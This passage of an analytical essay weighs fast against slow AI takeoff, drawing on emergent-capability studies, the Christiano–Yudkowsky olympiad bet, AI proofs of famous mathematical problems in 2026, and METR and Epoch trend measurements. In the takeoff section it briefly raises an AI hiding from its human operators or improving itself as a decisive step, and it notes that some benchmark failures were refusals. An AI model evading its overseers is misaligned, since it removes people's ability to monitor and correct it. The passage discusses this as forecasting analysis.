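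Chance can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at many small models that learned addition, differing only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The researchers tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, most models did either well or badly, with few in between. The researchers could show either a smooth climb or a sudden leap by choosing different seeds.

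Suppose the share of training runs that learn a skill rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three model sizes. The odds improve smoothly, but a company that trains one model of each size might see two failures and then a success. Leading developers could be surprised in this way because they seldom train a flagship model many times, given what each run costs. This probably matters less for general ability than for one skill, since a large model's skills are unlikely to all depend on the same piece of luck.

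### Seeing a skill before it appears

Abrupt gains would be much easier to prepare for if there were some earlier sign of them. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked for one by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them a little further on examples of a task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at an earlier stage of development than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data brings the rise earlier still. The researchers measured how the point of this rise moved as they used less data, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples a prompt would contain to forecast when an ordinary model would acquire the skill.

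They made the forecasts from a model with three billion parameters and checked them against models with seven and 13 billion. All four came close to the true point. The researchers then held back more and more of the data to see how early the method would have worked:

| Test | Compute at which the skill appeared ÷ compute needed to forecast it |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 |
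| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

This gives a developer that quadruples its compute every year about six months to a year of warning. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold range of compute over which OpenAI had predicted performance on tasks that its models could already partly do. They also forecast that Meta's Llama 2 would need about 325 billion parameters to start solving a set of hard programming problems. Its largest version has 70 billion, and they had no model of the forecast size to test.

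Their method has a more basic limit as a warning system, because somebody has to think of the ability first and collect examples of it. It would suit a government worried about a known danger, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. It offers little protection against an ability that nobody thought to test for, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

Later work has improved forecasts of ordinary progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no single formula fits them all. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past results. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. The low average is encouraging, but it could still hide a few large misses, which would be enough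 for a fast takeoff.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that formulas that predict loss well have generally been much less reliable for predicting performance on tasks, partly because further training can bring out very different abilities in models that used similar compute. The evidence so far therefore supports Christiano's view that progress is continuous more than it supports claims to know which skills will come next.

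### When an answer has to be right every time

The same effect appears in current models when a test demands consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and used the results to estimate how often it would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all.

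| Model | At least one of 16 right | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the most lenient score did not change, the single-try score rose by one point and the strictest rose by nine. Someone could use the same answers to argue that progress had stopped, continued slowly or surged. Stricter scoring also widens the gap between rival models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries have to be right.

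These results also show where the ten-step formula goes wrong. If every try were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra does so 92.4% of the time. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong, so they affect fewer groups of 16 than scattered errors would. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption of independence was not strictly true. When errors cluster, the rate of complete answers rises less steeply than the formula implies.

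The absolute scores need some caution because the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People got about 91% of the original questions right on a single try. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer, and counting those as correct would raise its strictest score to 67.4%.

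In 2021 Yudkowsky explained GPT-3's lack of applications by comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still really dumb. The exam gives some support to Yudkowsky's comparison, since a model can look nearly perfect on single questions and still be unfit for work that nobody checks. But in most work, unlike driving, people can check a paragraph or run a piece of code before relying on it, so companies have been able to sell unreliable models while improving them.

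Even on the strictest score, the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues ranked range from 18.6% to 92.4%, with no gap larger than 16 points between one model and the next. This is roughly what Christiano would expect, but the list mixes flagship models with cheaper ones, so it does not show how the best score rose over time.

### From one skill to a takeoff

Both views predict sudden rises in all-or-nothing scores, because both accept that small improvements can add up to a working whole. Such a rise is therefore almost no evidence for either. It would favour fast takeoff if it also appeared in scores that give partial credit, occurred between models only a few months and a small amount of compute apart, and involved a task on which many well-funded teams had been trying to improve performance. None of the language-model results above meets all these conditions. The bend that Du and colleagues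 found comes closest, but scores rose gradually after it.

Christiano can also point out that the economy contains tasks of every length. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of ten-step tasks but fewer than 1% of hundred-step tasks. At 99%, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Each long task may become feasible suddenly, but shorter ones become feasible earlier, so the combined value of all feasible tasks can rise smoothly. This is one reason researchers now track the length of tasks that AI can finish.

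Yudkowsky thinks the combined value matters less than whichever task decides the outcome, such as hiding from human operators or designing a better AI. If that task has a hundred steps, earlier success at ten-step tasks is a warning, and how much time it gives depends on how fast errors fall. To complete hundred-step tasks as reliably as it once completed ten-step ones, a model has to cut its errors per step about tenfold. If errors halve every year, this takes more than three years. If AI systems were improving themselves and errors halved every week, it would take less than a month, without any discontinuity in the underlying skill.

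## Mathematics, from the olympiad bet to famous open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which about 600 school students write proofs. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found they disagreed about how soon an AI could reach the gold-medal score.

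### A bet at 8% against 16%

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. Somebody had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to reach gold under the contest's time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano later took the figure to be exactly 16%. They staked their credit as forecasters, counted in bits of evidence:

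if an AI wins gold: log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if no AI wins gold: log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano

Both men thought a gold unlikely, so an observer would have learned almost nothing from the most probable outcome, a failure. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability and take more of the credit if he won, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 30%, the figure one reader posted, he would have gained almost two bits from a gold and lost 0.4 bits from a failure.

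Other people gave higher probabilities than Yudkowsky's 16%. One reader set up a play-money market on the question, and another reported betting it down from 58% to 40%. A third thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Play-money prices are a rough guide, but a forecaster who said 40% in 2022 would have gained 1.3 bits on Yudkowsky from a gold, more than Yudkowsky stood to gain on Christiano.

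### What Christiano said a gold would mean

Christiano wrote down in advance how losing the bet would change his forecasts, and the changes are large for one exam result. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. His probability of a hard (fast) takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3.

He also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and it had little economic importance. There was also no trend to extrapolate, and he was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in.

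He seems to have thought that a takeoff could be fast without a discontinuity. Otherwise, he could not consistently say that a gold has little to do with continuity and also that it would move him from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff. A gold would suggest to him that the pace of takeoff depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on steady gains from larger models. In that case, AI might improve very quickly once people with enough money decided to try.

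Christiano attached two conditions. A bronze or silver medal, which he guessed had about a 20% chance, would not change his view at all. His view would shift in the same direction, but less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

### From silver to gold

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of that year's six olympiad problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean. Some solutions took up to three days. The programs fell short of gold and exceeded the time limit, so under Christiano's stated rule their result did not count as evidence against slow, continuous progress.

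Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained when he would concede the bet in a comment on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write in ordinary or formal language, but it had to solve enough problems completely and work for no more than four and a half hours a day. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or pick the best of a hundred separate attempts. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The market stood at 45% at about that time.

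OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold that July. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), they did so over the same weekend, though only Google had officially entered and had its results certified by the organisers. Each system solved the same five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in prose. A reader of Christiano's 2022 post later reported that the market had resolved yes "with Paul confirming", which gave Yudkowsky his one bit.

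The bit measures which man forecast this contest better, not how far the gold should move anyone's view of takeoff. Under Christiano's second condition, his own probability should have risen, but to less than 50%. Half of the planned change, measured in bits, would have taken him from 30% to about 40%. How the companies won gold also weakens his reason for changing his mind. He had worried mainly that a specialised theorem prover might win in a lucky year. OpenAI credited its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computing power while the model worked on a problem, which looks more like steady improvement of a mainstream method than a special engineering project.

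### An unusually easy paper

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold revealed little about AI's progress, because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty in steps of five. He gave the 2025 problems these ratings:

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
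| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had five rated 25 or below, as only one other contest has since 2000. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. The sixth problem of 2025 was far beyond anything an AI had solved. The contest therefore showed only that the limit of the best systems was somewhere between 25 and 50, which people who followed the field already knew. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, because each system submitted one proof per problem and made no logical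 slips in five of them.

This is convincing about what anyone learned in July 2025, but the bet compared forecasts from early 2022. Someone who gave a gold medal an 8% chance then should count the strong systems of spring 2025 as part of the surprise. Christiano did so before the contest, when he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that this was the main reason the bet was going badly for him.

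Epoch AI's point does show that the result depended heavily on which problems the organisers chose. If they had chosen two hard combinatorics problems, the same systems might well have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits even though AI capabilities were the same. His percentile is more informative than the medal because it does not depend on one exam paper.

A reader of the 2022 post, a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had foreseen this kind of luck. The reader pointed out that five problems on the 2015 paper suited mechanical methods, so a machine might score 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth, a combinatorics problem. The 2025 systems got exactly that score and also failed on a combinatorics problem, although they were general models and not the specialised solver the reader had imagined.

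### The hardest problem

Christiano was more confident in a second forecast, which gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads. Since people could argue afterwards about which problem was hardest, he wrote a rule for choosing it. Problem 3 counts as the hardest if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. Otherwise, problem 6 does. He thought machines could solve much of geometry and some kinds of algebra mechanically, while combinatorics problems tend to need an idea specific to the problem.

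The rule made a difference in 2024. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and AlphaProof did not solve it. It did solve problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. If the hardest problem had been chosen by the students' scores, AlphaProof would have solved it, though probably too slowly to count. But Christiano had written his rule more than two years earlier, and his reason for it proved sound, since Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's proof of the hardest problem it solved as not very insightful.

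In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so the rule picks problem 6. No AI found the right answer, let alone a proof, so the event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen in any of the four years. He gets almost no credit for this against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits over him.

The forecast would have failed if it had run for one more year. In July 2026 several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the olympiad in Shanghai, according to the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). By then this was not very surprising. In January the blog's author had given an AI an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem.

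Over three contests, the best AI solved four problems, then five, then all six. Those scores look gradual, but the exam can't measure progress beyond six problems, and AI improved over the next few months by far more than the equivalent of one additional problem.

### From a silver medal to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 Christiano also expected AI to move slowly through the human range, from the ability of an ordinary competent person to that of the world's best expert. Yudkowsky had long thought this range was narrow compared with everything above and below it, so an improving AI might cross it quickly. Mathematics is now a good place to test how quickly AI crosses it.

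| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof reaches the olympiad's silver-medal score |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model resolves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| July 2026 | Several systems get a perfect olympiad score |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes hundreds of results in one day |
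| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine dates the problem to 1946. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

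The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took them about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and another model then took 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it as the most important AI proof up to then by a significant margin, a position it held for about ten weeks.

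Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, and those locations control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude on a proof of the hypothesis and a more general form of it. They released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning, but nobody yet understands the whole argument.

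From silver medal to Riemann took less than 28 months. Chess and Go programs needed longer to get from a roughly similar starting point to the top:

| Field | Strong amateur | Top of the human range | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1983, when Belle earned the American master title | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion | 14 |
| Go | about 2012 | 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 4 |
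| Mathematics | 2024, olympiad silver | 2026, Riemann hypothesis | 2.3 |

The starting points match only loosely, since an olympiad silver medallist is a gifted teenager and a chess master has usually played seriously for years. But this mismatch does not explain why progress was faster in mathematics. A student who wins silver normally needs a decade of training to become a leading research mathematician, and generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in mathematics was also faster when measured from a much lower starting level. Chess programs took thirty years to get from weak club play in 1967 to the world title, and Go programs took longer. In 2020, six years before the Riemann proof, most versions of GPT-3 could not add four-digit numbers.

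The top of the range is harder to define in mathematics than in a game, because there is no champion to beat and mathematicians do more than prove things. Several people told Planned Obsolescence that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write a good paper. Claude also had help from Alpöge. By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then left him behind near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Chess went through a similar stage for some years after 1997, when a skilled human working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone.

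Even with those reservations, Christiano's expectation failed badly in mathematics. The crossing took two years, which is not slow by the standard of any earlier case. Yudkowsky did not forecast this speed either. He gave an olympiad gold by 2025 only a 16% chance, and he almost certainly did not think a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later was more likely than that. He deserves some credit because the rapid crossing fits his general picture of a narrow human range, but he attached no dates or probabilities to that picture.

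### Money, rumours and a step change

Some of the advance from an olympiad gold to the Navier–Stokes proof came from spending more. A contest allows nine hours. If 10,000 agents had all worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent. The true figure is lower because OpenAI added agents as the effort went on, and the 2025 systems may also have explored many lines at once, but the difference is still very large. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

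OpenAI started on 1 September because its researchers had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. If they had heard it in December, the proof would probably have come in December. This is close to Christiano's view in 2022 that a gold medal would indicate that the pace of progress would depend on people's decisions and engineering effort. The timing doesn't fit a smooth trend line or a threshold inside the AI very well.

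The models themselves improved sharply that summer. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August and described its gains as a "step change". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working with Alpöge on related equations, has described nearly a year of slow progress with various AI tools before a breakthrough on 15 August. Both accounts could describe a discontinuity, but neither includes a series of earlier measurements, so nobody can convert the gain into years of previous progress as AI Impacts' method requires. Human research also tends to go slowly until a key idea arrives.

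Open problems also count only once they are fully solved, so the record of famous theorems would show sudden successes even if the underlying skill rose evenly. Less famous results give a fuller record. By mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions, according to Planned Obsolescence. In October OpenAI released several hundred more together. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the number at 722 and Williams at 706, while a lower count of 377 has also circulated. Fast, continuous progress would look like a steep climb through easier and then harder problems.

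### How the forecasters did

Progress in mathematics was much more continuous than predictable. Just before Alpöge's announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve one more of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance when someone asked it about a proof within 40 days.

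The 2035 date was a guess about the future, not a trend in past progress, so the gap between 2035 and 2026 isn't evidence of a nine-year discontinuity. A guess can be wrong because the forecaster didn't look at the trend. The Metaculus forecast had already moved by several years between July and November, which suggests that forecasters weren't following events closely.

Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which can't yet be used in a weapon but comes from a process that might soon produce material that can. He argued that the same methods should make AI good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

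Naming the problem beforehand matters. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, and that people noticed only those. That suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Snider (2026) notes in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Yudkowsky had named it as a dangerous threshold before the proof. But he named it as a warning sign and didn't make a forecast. He gave no probability that AI would prove the hypothesis by a certain date, and Christiano never said that it would not, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio between their views.

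Snider draws a more cheerful conclusion, considering it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in most of the real world. This order gives people a chance to use AI for safety research. At Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster who found mathematics well ahead of the January predictions judged in August that an AI was still very far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. If general intelligence arrived all at once when some missing component was added, as it seems to have done in humans on Yudkowsky's reading of evolution, we would expect the abilities to prove theorems and organise weddings to arrive closer together. Williams raises the possibility that the skill behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. This unevenness is some evidence against a single threshold, but not against a threshold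 in a particular skill, such as improving AI, which would be the most worrying.

### Whether rivals were close behind

On the slow-takeoff view, a leading system should have competitors nearly as good. Christiano did not apply this expectation to the olympiad bet because theorem proving was too neglected in 2022. By 2025 several of the richest AI companies were working on it, so he can no longer exempt mathematics for that reason.

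The 2025 olympiad strongly supported him on this point, because no company had a lead like AlphaFold 2's over its nearest rival. Two companies solved the same five problems and got the same score in the same weekend. Harmonic, a much smaller company whose model writes formal proofs, solved those five as well. A professor in Los Angeles said he had got the same result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that was already commercially available, by using a program to manage its attempts. Epoch AI points out that nobody had verified this. But even without that program, the model could solve the problem rated 25 in some of its attempts, and it came close to solving two others.

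The perfect scores of July 2026 also came from several systems, but perfect scores can't show which system is ahead. Work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, gives a clearer comparison. Three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Claude and OpenAI's own Codex to prove that, under a smooth outside force, speeds can grow without limit in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. On 20 November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, ending a lead of about ten weeks.

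These teams were not working in isolation, and the credit for Navier–Stokes is disputed. OpenAI says its people and agents saw none of the pair's unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The borrowing does not count against Christiano's view of takeoff. His argument relies on competitors catching up, and rumours, published results and shared tools are among the ordinary ways they do so.

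No other laboratory announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. A human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, produced a rival 940-page draft, but readers with AI tools reported problems in it within hours. OpenAI's release on 6 October had included a result on the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a narrower strip than mathematicians had established, rather than to a line, as the full hypothesis does. Alpöge's timeline begins with another OpenAI result from that day and ends with his proof on 16 November.

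A competitor had produced a precursor that led directly to the finished proof, as Christiano would expect. The precursor came 41 days before the proof. Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "before" contrasted five days with five years, and 41 days is much closer to five days. Mathematicians were still working through the October papers when the Riemann proof arrived.

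## Trend lines of general capability since 2024

Mathematics may be a special case, because computers can check proofs but not most other work. Two broader measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index, have both risen faster since 2024 than before, but neither contains a jump on the scale of those in AI Impacts' survey.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

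1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form, where the steepness is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

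chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^steepness)

A model with a two-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour ones, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The tasks are self-contained, so the comparison is with a new freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

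The first six figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, and the last two from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
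| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last figure is a minimum because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. Estimates below 16 hours are also rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over 12.

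In November 2026 METR updated its time horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can score, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

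### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version with nearly 40 of them. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once:

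expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Difficulty is estimated from the scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if they are connected by a chain of other models, each sharing a test with the next.

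Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### From seven months to four

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double depends on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time |
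|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days |

The exact figures depend on the choice of tasks. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. But both the earlier and newer sets show faster growth in the later years.

The index shows nearly the same change. It rose by about eight points a year before 2024 and has risen by about 15.5 a year since, according to a report by Tech Jacks Solutions on Epoch AI's figures from May 2026. At five points per doubling, those rates mean doubling every 7.5 months before 2024 and every 3.9 months since.

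Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks, and the length of tasks models can do starts doubling every four months instead of every seven.

| Months after the change | Old trend | New trend | Months ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 3 |
| 8 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 6 |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 9 |
| 24 | 10.8 hours | 64 hours | 18 |

After a year, the horizon has doubled three times. Three doublings took 21 months on the old trend, so AI is nine months ahead of it.

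This is a change of slope because the lead builds up over several releases. If developers release a better model every two months, each one delivers 3.5 months of progress at the old rate and adds six weeks to the lead. A discontinuity could also reach the same eight hours. Models would follow the old trend for ten months, to 2.7 hours, and the next release would deliver 11 months of progress in two months. If the old rate then returned, the lead would stay at nine months, whereas after a change of slope it keeps growing. Even so, at the new rate it would take more than 13 years to get ten years ahead, which AI Impacts requires of a single jump.

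### What reasoning models contributed

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, so the timing fits the faster trend.

Nobody has cleanly separated the causes of the recent speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of it to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier to get for the same effort. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains come mostly from letting models do more computation for each answer, an argument listed in the notes to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Both explanations suggest a boost that could run out. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget and grows tenfold a year,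 it takes up the whole budget after two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models may therefore explain much of the first acceleration but little of the second. The size of the second is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier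 rate depending on the analysis, and the estimate of about two falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

The arrival of reasoning models could also have been a jump. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, had a horizon of five minutes. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason, had a horizon of about an hour. That increase is about three and a half doublings, which would have taken nearly two years at the old rate, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a little over a year ahead of the old trend. Other models came out in between, so no single release accounts for the whole lead.

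The change was more abrupt on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard math problems. The best score was 2% until the end of 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. But the benchmark was only weeks old, so there was no earlier trend for calculating how many years of progress the jump represented.

### Whether Mythos stood above the line

Claude Mythos, a family of models above Anthropic's Opus family, is the most likely candidate for a jump in capability in 2026. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", partly because of further evidence from Anthropic, but could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

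METR's estimate for the early Mythos Preview has no upper limit, so it cannot be used to distinguish an ordinary step from a one-year jump. METR first posted an estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, corrected it to 12 hours in March, and added Mythos Preview 77 days after the first posting. A trend that started at 12 hours on 20 February and doubled every four months would have reached about 19 hours by then. A model a year ahead of that trend would have had a horizon of about 150 hours. With its tasks, METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was above 16 hours, which is consistent with both figures.

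Anthropic's own version of the index has a higher ceiling. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from METR's graph of this data that the unreleased models keep rising along a steeper line. He thinks this rules out a single step up at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, which would be consistent with the public models alone.

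Forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump, since Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay suspects this refers to the change in slope, in which case a bigger model could still have produced a one-off gain.

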